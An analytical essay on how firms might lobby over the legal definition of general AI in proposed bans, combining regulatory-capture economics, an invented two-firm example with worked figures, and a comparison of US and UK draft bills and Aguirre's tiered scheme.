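# How companies could use the legal definition of general AI against their competitors

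## What the line is and how a definition can favour one firm

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that performs a broad range of cognitive tasks at or above human level, usually while acting on its own. Some legislators and campaign groups want governments to ban it or halt work on it because people may be unable to control it. Some of these proposals would leave a large AI industry in place. Supporters often call the AI that would stay legal "tool AI", meaning AI intended to stay under human direction because it is narrow, weak or unable to act alone.

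A law of this kind needs a scope definition to separate the systems it permits from those it prohibits. If the definition keeps one company's product on sale but forces a rival's off the market, the first company gains an advantage it would otherwise have had to win with a better or cheaper product. An incumbent, a firm already selling a product that the law would permit, therefore has a reason to take an interest in the drafting. The fear is of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the interests of the firms they govern.

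### Why a ban needs a definition

No court could enforce a ban on "general AI" that left the term undefined, because experts disagree about what it covers. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in the UK's technology department, told Parliament in a written answer in December 2025 that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" around both AGI and superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Superintelligence usually means AI well beyond human ability, but draft laws blur the two. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of a bill by US members of Congress Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, counts a system as superintelligent if it merely matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, which most people would call general AI.

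A ban takes a product off the market rather than just making it more expensive to sell, as ordinary regulation does. Sanders and Casar also propose penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which usually means forced dissolution.

A small change in wording can greatly change which systems a definition covers. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook for people who draft AI laws, reprints the definition of AI that Congress enacted in a 2018 defence act. One part of it covers any system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight, or that can learn from experience" when it is exposed to new data. Because of the "or", a system that waits for a person's approval at every step still counts if it can learn. If the word were "and", that part of the definition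 would not cover the system.

The handbook's introduction gives another reason why American companies might now care more about how a statute is worded. Congress used to leave much of the interpretation of technical terms to government agencies. In its 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, the Supreme Court ended the doctrine under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term, but it is now riskier to leave vague words in a statute for later interpretation.

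### The terms, with a product for each

Dictation software on a phone is a plain case of tool AI. It only turns speech into text, and its user reads the result before sending it. The nearest commercial example of general AI is Astra, a model that OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders announced the bill on the same day.

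Autonomy and generality are two of the three properties that mainly distinguish these categories. Autonomy is how far a system carries out multi-step tasks without human direction or approval. A bot that bids in online auctions is highly autonomous because, once its owner has set a spending limit, it can buy items while the owner is asleep. Generality is how wide a range of tasks a system can do, including tasks its makers never built it for. Cavello and colleagues' handbook explains generality by comparing a pocket calculator with a general-purpose computer. The calculator's maker can foresee nearly everything buyers will do with it, unlike the computer's maker.

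Agency is the degree to which a system pursues goals by choosing actions. It is easily confused with autonomy, the ability to run unattended. A robot vacuum cleaner and the auction bot can both run unattended, but the vacuum cleaner has more agency. It maps the room, plans a path, steers round new obstacles and returns to its dock before the battery dies, while the bot follows one fixed rule, such as "raise the bid by a dollar until the limit". The 2018 defence act also has a clause on agency, which covers a software agent or robot that achieves goals through perception, planning and action and, read literally, includes the vacuum cleaner.

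*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, an essay against building AGI, treats systems that combine autonomy, generality and high capability as dangerous, but does not treat any of these properties as alarming alone. The auction bot has only autonomy. A small language model is general, but neither autonomous nor very capable. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, is highly capable but completely narrow. The essay would permit all of these, require "major efforts to manage" systems that combine two of the properties, and ban systems that combine all three.

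That scheme is clear for extreme cases but much less so for those in the middle, where many commercial products now sit. A leading chat model is already general and capable. Whether it is also autonomous depends partly on scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps so that it can act as an agent. The same model can therefore fall on either side of the line, depending on how a company packages it. A legislature that wants to ban only the dangerous combination will probably have to address autonomy, and the obvious way to do so is to refer to human approval.

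### Two firms and one clause

In an invented case, two firms, Alder and Birch, each sell an AI assistant that handles a company's accounts. It reads invoices, checks them against orders, chases missing paperwork and prepares payments. The two products run on equally capable models and make the same number of mistakes. Alder's assistant waits for a clerk to click "approve" before every step, while Birch's runs from start to finish and sends the clerk a report.

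Parliament then bans general AI but exempts tools, and the exemption doesn't cover any system that acts "without human approval of each step". Alder's product is now exempt as a tool and Birch's is banned, though the two can do exactly the same things.

Birch could add a button, and how much the clause hurts Birch depends on how much of its customers' time the button takes. If a typical batch of invoices takes 40 steps and a clerk needs ten seconds to look at each one, the clerk spends nearly seven minutes on each batch. Alder's customers already spend this time and have organised their offices around it, but Birch's customers chose Birch to avoid it. Even if the programming took only a week, the product would lose its selling point.

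Other drafts of the clause, each of which a reasonable person could describe as "requiring human control", give quite different results.

| The law permits a system only if... | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| a person approves each step | legal as sold | must give up its main selling point |
| a person approves each payment | legal as sold | legal after adding one prompt |
| a person can stop it at any time | legal as sold | legal as sold, if it has a stop button |
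| it cannot run without approval | illegal if a user can switch the prompts off | illegal |

The last row should worry Alder. If its approval prompts are a setting, a customer or a hacker can turn them off, leaving a product much like Birch's. Sanders and Casar's summary has similar language, though about capabilities rather than approval. Their definition covers systems that "can easily be modified" to show the forbidden abilities. An incumbent in Alder's position would want the first row and fight hard against the last.

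### Accident, lobbying and good reasons

If Parliament enacted the first row and Alder profited, the profit alone would not show that Alder bought the law. The effect of the clause, its origin and its merit are three separate matters.

The effect can be accidental. Cavello and colleagues found that drafters often reuse old definitions whole or with light changes, with little awareness of the assumptions behind them. Reusing the definition in the 2018 defence act could easily cause trouble. Congress wrote it to help the military coordinate and pay for AI, where breadth does little damage, and the handbook's entry describes it as broad enough to cover nearly any intelligent system. Someone who copied it into a ban would outlaw a great many products without having any company in mind.

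Legislators also target particular companies openly, without prompting from a rival. The handbook describes the EU's approach to general-purpose AI as meant to capture specific major AI companies, through tools such as compute thresholds, which are legal limits stated as a number of computing operations. It compares this to the EU's rules for online platforms, which class a platform as "very large" at 45 million monthly users. A definition that burdens some firms more than others may have exactly the effect elected politicians intended.

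Lobbying can help explain how a clause got into the definition. Alder may have sent the drafters the phrase "approval of each step", or may have found it in the draft and worked to keep it there. A letter from Alder would show that it wanted the clause, but not whether the clause is good, because companies lobby for sensible rules as well as selfish ones.

Alder can make a respectable safety case for its exception, drawing on a source with no commercial interest in accounting software. *Engineering the future* calls for systems under "meaningful human control", which partly requires people to stay closely involved in what a system does and make the key decisions themselves. Giving a clerk an approve button sounds like a fair attempt at this, although a clerk who clicks "approve" 400 times a day may stop reading what they approve. But the essay also allows some autonomy if a guarantee limits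 what the system can do. Such a guarantee consists of a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe that number, which Birch might be able to supply. A law based on the whole argument would therefore have a wider exception than the invented act, which lets firms qualify only by Alder's method.

The same clause can be an accident, a product of lobbying and a safety measure. For example, a drafter might copy "human approval" from an older statute without considering the accounting trade. Alder then notices that the clause helps it and spends a year lobbying against amendments, while independent engineers sincerely testify that approval catches errors. Anyone who looks into why the clause exists will find evidence for all three explanations.

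### A test for real cases

It helps, then, to put narrower questions to each case, ones that documents and prices can answer:

1. Did an incumbent ask for the wording?
2. Did the wording burden rivals more than the incumbent itself?
3. Did the legislature or regulator adopt it?

Evidence that a firm asked for a definition comes from lobbying disclosures, responses to public consultations, leaked emails and marked-up drafts. This evidence is patchy because much lobbying happens in conversation, so a lack of records is only weak evidence that nobody asked. Showing that the definition favours the firm requires comparing costs across firms, as with Alder and Birch, since a firm that complains loudly about a rule may still gain an advantage over its competitors. Comparing the firm's proposed text with the final one is usually enough to tell whether its wording was adopted.

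The pattern of answers matters more than any single answer. If a company asked for a wording and got it, but the wording burdens all firms equally, that is ordinary lobbying. If the wording hurts rivals but there is no sign that the company asked for it, the harm is more likely accidental. If a company asked for a clause that would hurt its rivals and didn't get it, the attempt shows its motive and the failure shows that something prevented it from succeeding.

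Three yes answers justify a strong suspicion, but its weight depends on whether the wording had an independent justification. Two signs of one are that people without a stake proposed the same thing before the firm did, and that no milder wording would have served the purpose as well. Alder's clause shows only the first sign. Even three yes answers and no independent justification don't prove that the firm's request caused the result, because a legislature can write a bad clause on its own.

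### Where the bills stand

No ban on general AI or superintelligence is in force in December 2026. The Sanders–Casar bill, which would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until federal rules exist, is still only a proposal and is unlikely to pass Congress (Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026). In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a superintelligence ban on 8 September without government support (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

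So far, neither bill looks like the work of an incumbent. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that the British bill was drafted by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the risk of human extinction. Private members' bills like this one very rarely become law. Current employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the American bill, but their endorsements are not company requests, and one of them, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, told the press that he was not speaking for his employer. The American bill also seems to burden the leading laboratories, which would be surprising if they had shaped it for their own benefit. Reason's opinion article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill would outlaw models these laboratories already have, based on the sponsors' own description of what those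 models can do.

But the drafting is far from finished. Casar said in November that a "skinny bill", confined to AI that builds better AI, would be an important priority in the new Congress. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that British ministers are exploring narrower measures on national security risks. Narrowing a ban requires new wording on what it covers, and a company whose products the broad version would outlaw has good reason to propose that wording.

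Until a legislature adopts such words, nobody can measure what a ban did to Birch, so the third question of the test has no answer for general AI. The evidence has to be indirect. Economic theory can show when a firm would gain from a wording, but not whether any firm has tried to get one adopted. Draft bills and technical tests show which products a definition would cover and whether an inspector could identify them. Past disputes over what counts as a security, a medical device or an automated vehicle are completed cases with winners and losers, in industries whose products change more slowly than AI. Bad behaviour is part of what made the famous cases famous, so they may not be typical, and systematic studies of lobbying are needed to estimate roughly how often firms get what they ask for.

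## Economic theory: when a firm gains from the wording of a rule

Spending money to get the phrase "approval of each step" into law would be an investment for Alder. Alder has to weigh what the phrase would be worth against the cost of the attempt and the chance that it might fail. Economists worked out most of the theory for this kind of decision between 1971 and 1983, with industries such as trucking and coal in mind.

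### Why an industry may prefer a barrier to cash

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits from it. He rejected the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. He listed four things an industry can seek from government: money, control over the entry of new firms, help against substitute products, and enforced prices.

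A cash subsidy attracts new firms, which then claim a share of it. American oil refiners had import quotas that cost the public about $5 billion a year. By Stigler's figures, the refiners would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive if they had not had to share it with newcomers. He concluded that industries avoid asking for money unless they have an "acceptable device" for limiting who receives it. A scope definition can be such a device, because even without naming a company, it can describe one company's product so closely that few others share the benefit.

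Stigler's main example also concerns a legal distinction. By the early 1930s American railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks, and every state limited how large and heavy a truck could be. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the train. A loaded truck does the same damage to a road however many stations it serves, so the distinction seems to have had no purpose except to protect the railways.

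He then compared weight limits across 48 states. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where the average rail journey was longer (trucks competed less well over long distances), and where a larger share of the roads had good surfaces. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The link with road surfaces suggests that legislators were also protecting the roads. The comparison can't show whether the railways asked for the limits, only that the limits tended to fit the interests involved.

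### Moral campaigners and profiteers

A company can rarely tell a legislator that it wants a rival off the market, but Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains that it may not have to, because other people may support the same law on moral grounds. Baptists in the United States campaigned on moral grounds for laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because they shut down the legal competition for a day. Yandle had noticed something similar in the 1970s while reviewing proposed federal regulations. He expected businesses to welcome his efforts to get rid of costly rules, but found that some were afraid he would succeed.

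In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that bootleggers usually care more about a rule's details than its principle. They would not have supported a ban on Sunday drinking, which might have suited the Baptists but would have taken away the bootleggers' customers.

His best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power station to install scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulphur from smoke, even if the station burned low-sulphur coal. If Congress had only limited emissions, a station could have complied by buying low-sulphur coal from the western states. The scrubber requirement removed much of the reason to buy it. Eastern producers of high-sulphur coal and most environmental groups welcomed the requirement.

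Like the scrubber requirement, Alder's clause prescribes a method (a person clicks "approve") rather than a result, such as a maximum rate of wrong payments. Some people who fear losing control of AI will sincerely support the method. One could test Alder's motive by offering it a draft that also admits any product with an equally low error rate. A company interested only in safety has little reason to object to that draft. Yandle expected companies that already use or own a particular technology to resist result-based standards, because those standards help competitors that find a cheaper way to comply.

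### When higher costs for rivals raise profits

In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) explained when a company profits from this kind of rule. They compared raising a competitor's costs with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive out a competitor and hopes to recover the money later. A company that raises a competitor's costs doesn't have to sell at a loss first. The competitor sells less, so the company can immediately raise its own price or take more of the market, even if the competitor stays in business. They also noted that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the company behind it almost nothing.

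In their model one dominant firm sets the price, and many small rivals each sell as much as is worth selling at that price. If a rule raises the rivals' costs, they offer less, and the dominant firm can charge more for the quantity it was already selling. It gains if

Δp > ΔAC

where Δp is the rise in the price it can charge for its original quantity, and ΔAC is the rise in its own average cost of producing that quantity. With straight-line supply and demand curves, the model gives a simple formula for the price rise:

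Δp = ΔMC × s / (s + d)

Here ΔMC is the increase in rivals' cost of serving one more customer. For each dollar the price rises, rivals will take on s more customers and d customers will give up the product altogether.

Suppose 100,000 businesses buy accounting assistants at $100 a month. Alder serves 60,000 of them at a cost of $85 each. Birch and other small firms serve the remaining 40,000. For each dollar the price rose, the small firms would take on 3,000 more customers and 1,000 businesses would stop buying.

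Parliament now requires a person to approve each step. Birch and the other small firms comply by hiring people to approve the steps, which costs them $20 a month per customer. Alder already has the button but must document it, which costs $3. The formula gives a price rise of $20 × 3,000 / 4,000, or $15. After subtracting its $3 cost, Alder gains $12 a month on each of its 60,000 customers.

It can make even more profit by charging less than $115 and taking customers from its rivals. The middle column below shows its most profitable choice. The last column shows what happens if the small firms can't comply at all and no new firm replaces them.

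| | No clause | Clause costs rivals $20 | Clause bans rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $100 | $109 | $144 |
| Alder's customers | 60,000 | 84,000 | 56,000 |
| Rivals' customers | 40,000 | 7,000 | 0 |
| Alder's monthly profit | $0.90 million | $1.76 million | $3.14 million |

Alder would gain from the clause even if its own costs rose by $14, so real compliance costs don't rule out a commercial motive. The result depends heavily on what else customers can buy. If human bookkeepers were nearly as cheap, and 27,000 businesses would go back to them for each dollar the price rose, the price could rise by only $2. Alder would then lose money from the clause, because the increase wouldn't cover its $3 in added costs.

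These figures use costs that grow with the number of customers. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, notes that earlier theory concentrated on such costs, and examines fixed costs instead. If the law required every supplier to buy a $600,000 audit each year, Alder would pay 83 cents a month per customer, while a rival with 4,000 customers would pay $12.50. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman sees this effect in drug approval and in the American bank reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks closed or sold up. He accepts that such rules may still do more good than harm.

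### A ban as an extreme cost

Exclusion by definition occurs when complying costs rivals more than they could ever recover. In the example, this happens at about $57 per customer. Above that figure, the small firms can't make money even at a price of $144, so a higher compliance cost or a ban would have the same effect.

But a ban on a product rarely covers every version of it. If Birch can redesign its product to comply for $20 a customer, the market ends up in the middle column, even if the statute calls the rule a ban. The cost of the cheapest legal redesign therefore determines the size of the advantage.

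### Whether to lobby

Lobbying is worth the money if

q × G > L

where q is how much it raises the probability of getting the wording, G is the extra profit over the life of the rule, and L is the cost of lobbying. In the $20 case Alder gains $864,000 a month, or about $31 million over three years. A $1 million campaign pays for itself if it raises the chance of success by a little over 3 percentage points. For the outright ban, a little over 1 point is enough.

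The losers have more at stake in total but less reason to fight the ban. Customers lose about $3.4 million a month, more than Alder gains, but that averages $34 each, too little for any of them to hire a lobbyist. The small firms lose all their profits, only $267,000 a month combined. Investors who expect Birch to grow might still spend more on fighting the ban than current profits would justify. Stigler described the same imbalance in politics generally. Voters have little reason to study policies that cost each of them a small amount, while an industry with a great deal at stake will put votes and money behind a cooperative politician.

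Organised buyers can change this. Stigler found that states with many livestock, where farmers would have to pay the vets, introduced licences for vets later than other states. If Alder sold to ten large banks instead of 100,000 small businesses, the banks would probably read the bill.

Alder also has a free-rider problem, because any other company whose product has an approve button benefits from Alder's campaign without paying for it. This gives Alder a reason to ask for wording that fits its own product and few others.

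### Why the definition is a good place to lobby

Officials have their own reasons to like a clause such as Alder's. Yandle came to think that regulators try to minimise their own costs, including those of making mistakes and enforcing the law. A simple rule that applies to everyone gives them fewer decisions to get wrong. It is also easier to enforce, since an inspector can check for an approve button in an afternoon, whereas checking Birch's error rate might take months and require a statistician.

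The subject is also technical, which keeps most people from getting involved. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, studied how American agencies write detailed rules, mainly on pollution. The law requires an agency to consider everything that outsiders submit, and almost nothing limits how much they submit. Companies can send comments, studies, follow-up memos and petitions until groups with less money can no longer keep up. Wagner calls this information capture, meaning control over a decision through an excess of information that takes time and money to process. It can happen even when officials are determined to resist it, and even when the companies aren't trying to manipulate anyone.

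This argument fits agencies better than legislatures, since members of Congress can ignore their mail. It would matter most for AI if a statute banned "general AI" and told an agency to define the term. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes a related prediction that large technology companies will shape AI rules because agencies lack expertise and turn to the industry for it. The prediction is part of a case against new technology laws in general, and it rests on theory and older examples.

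Regulators' dependence on industry information isn't always a sign of something wrong. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* (Moss and Carpenter, 2014) discusses a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty in which honest regulators of a complex industry can produce rules that favour it because they need its knowledge. The public may still be better off than if the government had banned the activity or left it unregulated.

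### Precise lines and vague ones

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when the content of the law is decided. With a rule, the lawmaker decides in advance what people may do, while a standard such as "reasonable care" leaves a court or agency to decide after they have acted. "Approval of each step" is a rule in this sense and "meaningful human control" is a standard. Kaplow was comparing the costs of making and applying law, but the difference in timing also affects lobbying.

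A company that wants a precise definition has to secure it before the law passes. If it succeeds, it gets a dependable advantage and can stop paying lobbyists until someone proposes an amendment. But everyone can read the definition, so Birch can calculate its losses as easily as Alder can calculate its gains, and may find a cheap redesign that satisfies the text.

If the line is vague, the important arguments come later, in guidance, enforcement decisions and lawsuits. These can go on for years, which suits a company with a permanent legal department. Birch might win and still fail because its customers and investors wouldn't wait for the ruling. But Alder can't be sure of the outcome either, because a court may decide that clicking "approve" 400 times a day isn't meaningful control. So a company should prefer a precise line if its advantage depends on a superficial feature, but may prefer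 a vague one if it can outlast its rivals in court.

### Objections

Companies often want no rule at all. Moss and Carpenter think that pressure to weaken regulation is now probably much more common than attempts to use it against competitors. The example shows why, since Alder earns $0.90 million a month with no law. If a ban passes, it earns $3.14 million a month with its preferred wording and nothing if the wording also covers its own product. If those are the only two possible outcomes of a ban, Alder should want one only when it has at least a 29% chance of getting its preferred wording, and few companies can be that confident of what a legislature will do.

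Once a ban looks certain, though, Alder will have to close unless it gets favorable wording, so it has more reason than ever to lobby over the definition. It may be thinking only of its own survival when it asks for an exemption that doesn't cover Birch.

An incumbent's products also change. Yandle pointed out that new technology can leave companies restricted by the rules that once protected them. The American telephone monopoly AT&T was barred from growing markets that the telephone companies' own inventions had helped to create. AI changes faster than telephones did. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers update models almost weekly. The first "reasoning" models, which developers train further to work through problems, were among the most advanced available, yet many legal thresholds did not cover them. If Alder's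 customers want unattended software two years from now, Alder's own clause will restrict it. Such rapid change should make companies cautious about asking for strict definitions, and it shortens the period over which they can expect to gain from them.

Incumbents disagree with each other, too. A company that sells a general chatbot with no ability to act wants the law to restrict autonomy, while one that sells a specialised trading program that runs unattended wants it to restrict generality. Stigler thought organised opponents could weaken, delay or prevent a measure. The companies could also agree on a definition that exempts the chatbot, the trading program and Alder's assistant. This would satisfy three established companies, and the burden would fall on firms that don't exist yet. Yandle treats grandfather clauses, which exempt existing products from a new rule, as a clue that this sort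 of bargain was made.

The objection most relevant to the rest of the evidence is that who gained from a rule doesn't prove what the rule was for. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain that scholars have followed Stigler in making this inference. They write that a son who argued with his father days before the father's murder is a reasonable suspect, but the argument alone wouldn't convict him. One of their examples is a workplace limit on cotton dust. Large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the limit once they had complied, and an economist inferred that they now valued it as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the difficulty of changing any American law, or public support could explain the rule's survival equally well.

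Closer research has overturned at least one famous case. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and historians often attributed the decision to quiet influence by existing stations. Moss and Carpenter report that a re-examination found essentially no evidence of improper influence. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision.

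A law may still be worth having even if capture is proven. Moss and Carpenter call capture weak if the regulation still does more good than harm, and strong if it doesn't. A ban that prevented a catastrophe could easily be worth having even with Alder's clause in it. It would be sensible to keep the ban and rewrite the clause.

### Where to expect the tactic

If the theory is right, an incumbent should be more likely to try for a favourable definition when:

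- **Some restriction is likely to pass anyway.** Before that point, the same company will usually oppose the law.
- **Its current and next products fall on the same side of the line.** If a company about to launch an unattended agent lobbies for approval of every step, commercial advantage is a poor explanation.
- **Few other companies would qualify.** With a dozen beneficiaries, either a trade association does the lobbying or nobody does.

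The attempt should be more likely to work when:

- **Campaigners with no financial stake want the same words.** A company asking alone should do worse.
- **The losers are small, scattered or not yet in business.** Large buyers and rival incumbents should be able to block the wording or dilute it.
- **Officials settle the definition in a technical proceeding.** Companies should win less often when newspapers are arguing about the same line.
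- **Redesign is expensive.** If rivals are back on sale within a few months, the company got its wording but little profit from it.

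## The draft texts: which products each definition would permit or ban

According to economic theory, Alder would care about single words in a ban. Two bills in the US Congress and the appendices of an essay, all from 2025 and 2026, are detailed enough to show which words those might be. None has a phrase that would help Alder as much as "approval of each step", but each would treat some products much more harshly than others that do similar work.

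### Aguirre's tiers and safe harbours

The most elaborate scheme is in *Compute accounting technical details*, the appendices to *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that proposes permitting tool AI and banning AGI. Anthony Aguirre wrote it in his own name. He is a scientist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He sorts AI systems by how many of three properties they have in strong form, and names products he would permit and products he would ban.

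- **Autonomy** is strong if the system performs many-step tasks or takes complex real-world actions "without significant human oversight or intervention", or "can easily be made to". Self-driving cars and financial trading bots have it. GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, does not.
- **Generality** is strong if the system has a wide scope, performs tasks its makers did not specifically train it for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 has it. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does not.
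- **Intelligence** is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, for a general model, does so across a broad range. AlphaFold and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, have it. GPT-4 and Apple's Siri do not.

The number of strong properties sets the tier, and the tier sets what a developer must do.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
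| 0 | none strong | nothing | nothing |
| 1 | one strong | nothing | possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | two strong | registration | safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | all three strong | government approval of a safety plan | safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, a kill switch nobody can remove, and other specifications |
| 4 | over the compute cap | prohibited | prohibited |

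A safety case is a developer's argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The compute cap is 10²⁷ operations for training or 10²⁰ operations per second when running.

The table is less strict than the essay's main text, where Aguirre writes that the gate "must remain closed" to systems that combine all three properties. The table puts those systems in tier 3, where a developer could sell one after meeting very demanding conditions. The outright ban starts at tier 4, which covers "any model that also exceeds" the cap. It is unclear whether "also" limits the ban to models with all three properties or whether the ban covers every model over the cap, including a narrow weather model.

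Aguirre would also impose strict liability on developers of highly general, capable and autonomous systems, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. Liability would be joint and several, so the victim could collect the whole sum from any one of the companies responsible. Several safe harbours would return a developer to ordinary liability. The first three cover "weak" AI, which is roughly below expert level at its intended tasks; "narrow" AI, which has a fixed and quite limited set of tasks; and "passive" AI, which has very little ability to act or carry out complex tasks without direct human involvement, "even under modest modification". The others cover systems with a safety guarantee and models below the compute cap by a factor of at least ten. An "and/or" links the first three, so meeting one of them should be enough.

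Most of these safe harbours would require the developer to write a safety case and have an agency or accredited auditor approve it. The one exception is the compute safe harbour, which would require only credible estimates.

Aguirre proposes that "company consortia", working with NGOs and government agencies, develop the standards that define these terms and decide how regulators grant safe harbours. Of everything in the three texts, this gives an incumbent the most direct opportunity to shape the rules against its competitors. A company that doesn't exist yet can't join a consortium, so if Birch is two years from being founded, it will have no say while Alder's engineers help define "passive". Aguirre presumably wants the large AI companies involved because they know the systems best, and the essay hardly favours them overall, since it would outlaw their main ambition.

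### Hawley and Blumenthal: all three conditions, and no ban

Hawley and Blumenthal (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill numbered S. 2938, define artificial superintelligence as AI that exhibits, "or can easily be modified to exhibit", all of three characteristics:

1. It can let a device or program operate autonomously and effectively "for long stretches of time in open-ended environments", in pursuit of broad objectives.
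2. It can let a device or program "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
3. It can potentially modify or enhance its own functions independently, in ways that "could plausibly" let it escape human control, creating "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

Under this definition, a system must meet all three conditions to count as superintelligence. The third is particularly hard to pin down. The words "potentially" and "could plausibly" make it easy to meet, but a defence lawyer might dispute the phrase about unprecedented risks.

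Nothing becomes illegal when a system meets all three conditions. The bill would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme to help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and to draw up options for preventing it, including nationalisation. A company has little to gain immediately from a definition used only for a study. It might gain more later, because the department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements, and whoever drafts that system could copy the definition.

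The bill's obligations depend on a separate compute threshold. Anyone who develops a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join the testing programme and hand over its code, training data and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. Selling or releasing such a system without complying would cost at least $1 million a day. The threshold applies regardless of what the system can do or whether a person approves its actions.

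### Sanders and Casar: one trait is enough

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses similar language as the basis for a crime, whereas senators wrote the definition in S. 2938 to guide a study. The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September 2026 defines superintelligence as AI that exhibits "or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This closely matches the second condition in S. 2938, so the drafters probably started from that bill. Under the new definition, a system qualifies by meeting that condition alone or by being able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

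Sanders and Casar introduced the bill itself on 23 September, and the press described a narrower definition. Cappelletti (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill covers a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also uses "exceeds", and Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. If these reports are precise, the sponsors dropped the word "match" within three weeks, and a system only as good as people would no longer count as superintelligence.

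The reports may not be that precise, though. On the day the summary appeared with "match or exceed", the sponsors' press release, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described systems that "surpass human intelligence". Short descriptions of the bill tend to leave out "match" even when the longer wording contains it. "Exceed" is still the better-supported reading of the introduced bill, but it isn't certain.

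This difference matters less because the bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which Reason quotes as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the six characteristics the bill lists. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the capacity to get round restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call also lists a system's capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Reason and Roll Call both treat the precursors as grounds for a ban, but Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign to watch for.

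A temporary pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. From then on, companies would need a charter to build or sell such systems.

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit opposed to building superintelligence, published a draft treaty that relies much more on counting computing operations. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². A limit that low reduces the need to define intelligence or autonomy, but it could also stop products that nobody would call general.

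### Five products under three texts

Five invented products show how far the texts diverge.

The first product is a general assistant that matches professionals at most office work but beats them at little of it. It asks the user to approve each step, but the user can turn these prompts off. The second is the same assistant sold without the prompts. The third is a bundle of twenty specialist models, each as good as a professional in one field. A program called a router splits up each request, assigns each part to a model, passes work between the models and finishes without supervision.

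The fourth product is an open-weight general model, meaning anyone can download its weights and run it. It is almost as able as the assistant but has no tools, so it can only produce text. The fifth product designs proteins better than any human and does nothing else.

The table is based on a plain reading of the definitions. A regulator or court could read them differently, and readers can't tell from the wording why anyone chose it.

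| Product and training operations | Keep the Future Human | Hawley and Blumenthal | Sanders and Casar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant with approval, 3 × 10²⁶ | uncertain: tier 2 or 3 | testing duties; probably not superintelligence | pause; ban likely |
| Assistant without approval, 3 × 10²⁶ | tier 3 | testing duties; probably not superintelligence | pause; ban likely |
| Bundle, 20 models of 8 × 10²⁴ each | uncertain: tier 1, 2 or 3 | duties uncertain | pause and ban both uncertain |
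| Open-weight model, 6 × 10²⁵ | uncertain: tier 2 or 3 | no duties | pause; ban likely |
| Protein designer, 5 × 10²⁴ | tier 1 | no duties | no pause; ban uncertain |

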